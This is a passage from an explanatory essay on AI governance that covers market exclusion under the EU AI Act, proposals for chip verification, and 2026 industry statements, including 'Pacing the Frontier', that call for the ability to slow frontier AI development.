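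Market exclusion, the last of the four, would bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. This would give countries without their own AI companies some power over those that have them. Europe's experience suggests that the power is real. In 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then took it back. The Commission's authority to withdraw a model, which predates Aguirre's statement by two years, already resembles what he wants. A small country would have less leverage, because a company could do without its customers. Exclusion also can't remove a model whose weights people have already downloaded, or stop a company from building something dangerous for its own use.

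For a later agreement between the United States and China, Brakel also proposed public investment in hardware that can verify what AI chips are doing. This would help fill a gap in the pause letter. He claimed that heads of state had recognised "for the first time" that companies alone can't manage the risks of AI. The September text does not quite say this, and the EU's governments had already accepted the point when they adopted the AI Act in 2024.

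### Company leaders who want to slow down

By 2026 some of the pressure for a slower pace came from inside the industry. In early June Anthropic warned of the risks of recursive self-improvement and raised the possibility of a slowdown or pause. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic planned to bring policymakers, researchers and civil society together to discuss the subject. FLI welcomed the warning in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026), where it recalled its 2023 letter and conceded that it "was not heeded".

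The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. Fortune counted more than 1,200 signers from the leading AI companies, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In September, according to Brakel, Amodei and Altman proposed inspectors who would test their systems on site.

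These requests rest on much the same argument as the pause letter, but the July signers wanted the ability to slow down, while FLI wanted companies to slow down immediately. An executive who asks the government for a way to slow down can keep speeding up development until the government provides it. By then the executives had their own evidence, including what their systems had done, and nothing connects their change of tone to FLI.

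None of the laws or declarations described here prohibits superintelligence, and the word does not appear in either 2026 declaration. The September signers wanted states to meet when AI crosses a threshold but did not agree on what to do next. The US Congress has not passed Senator Sanders's proposed ban.
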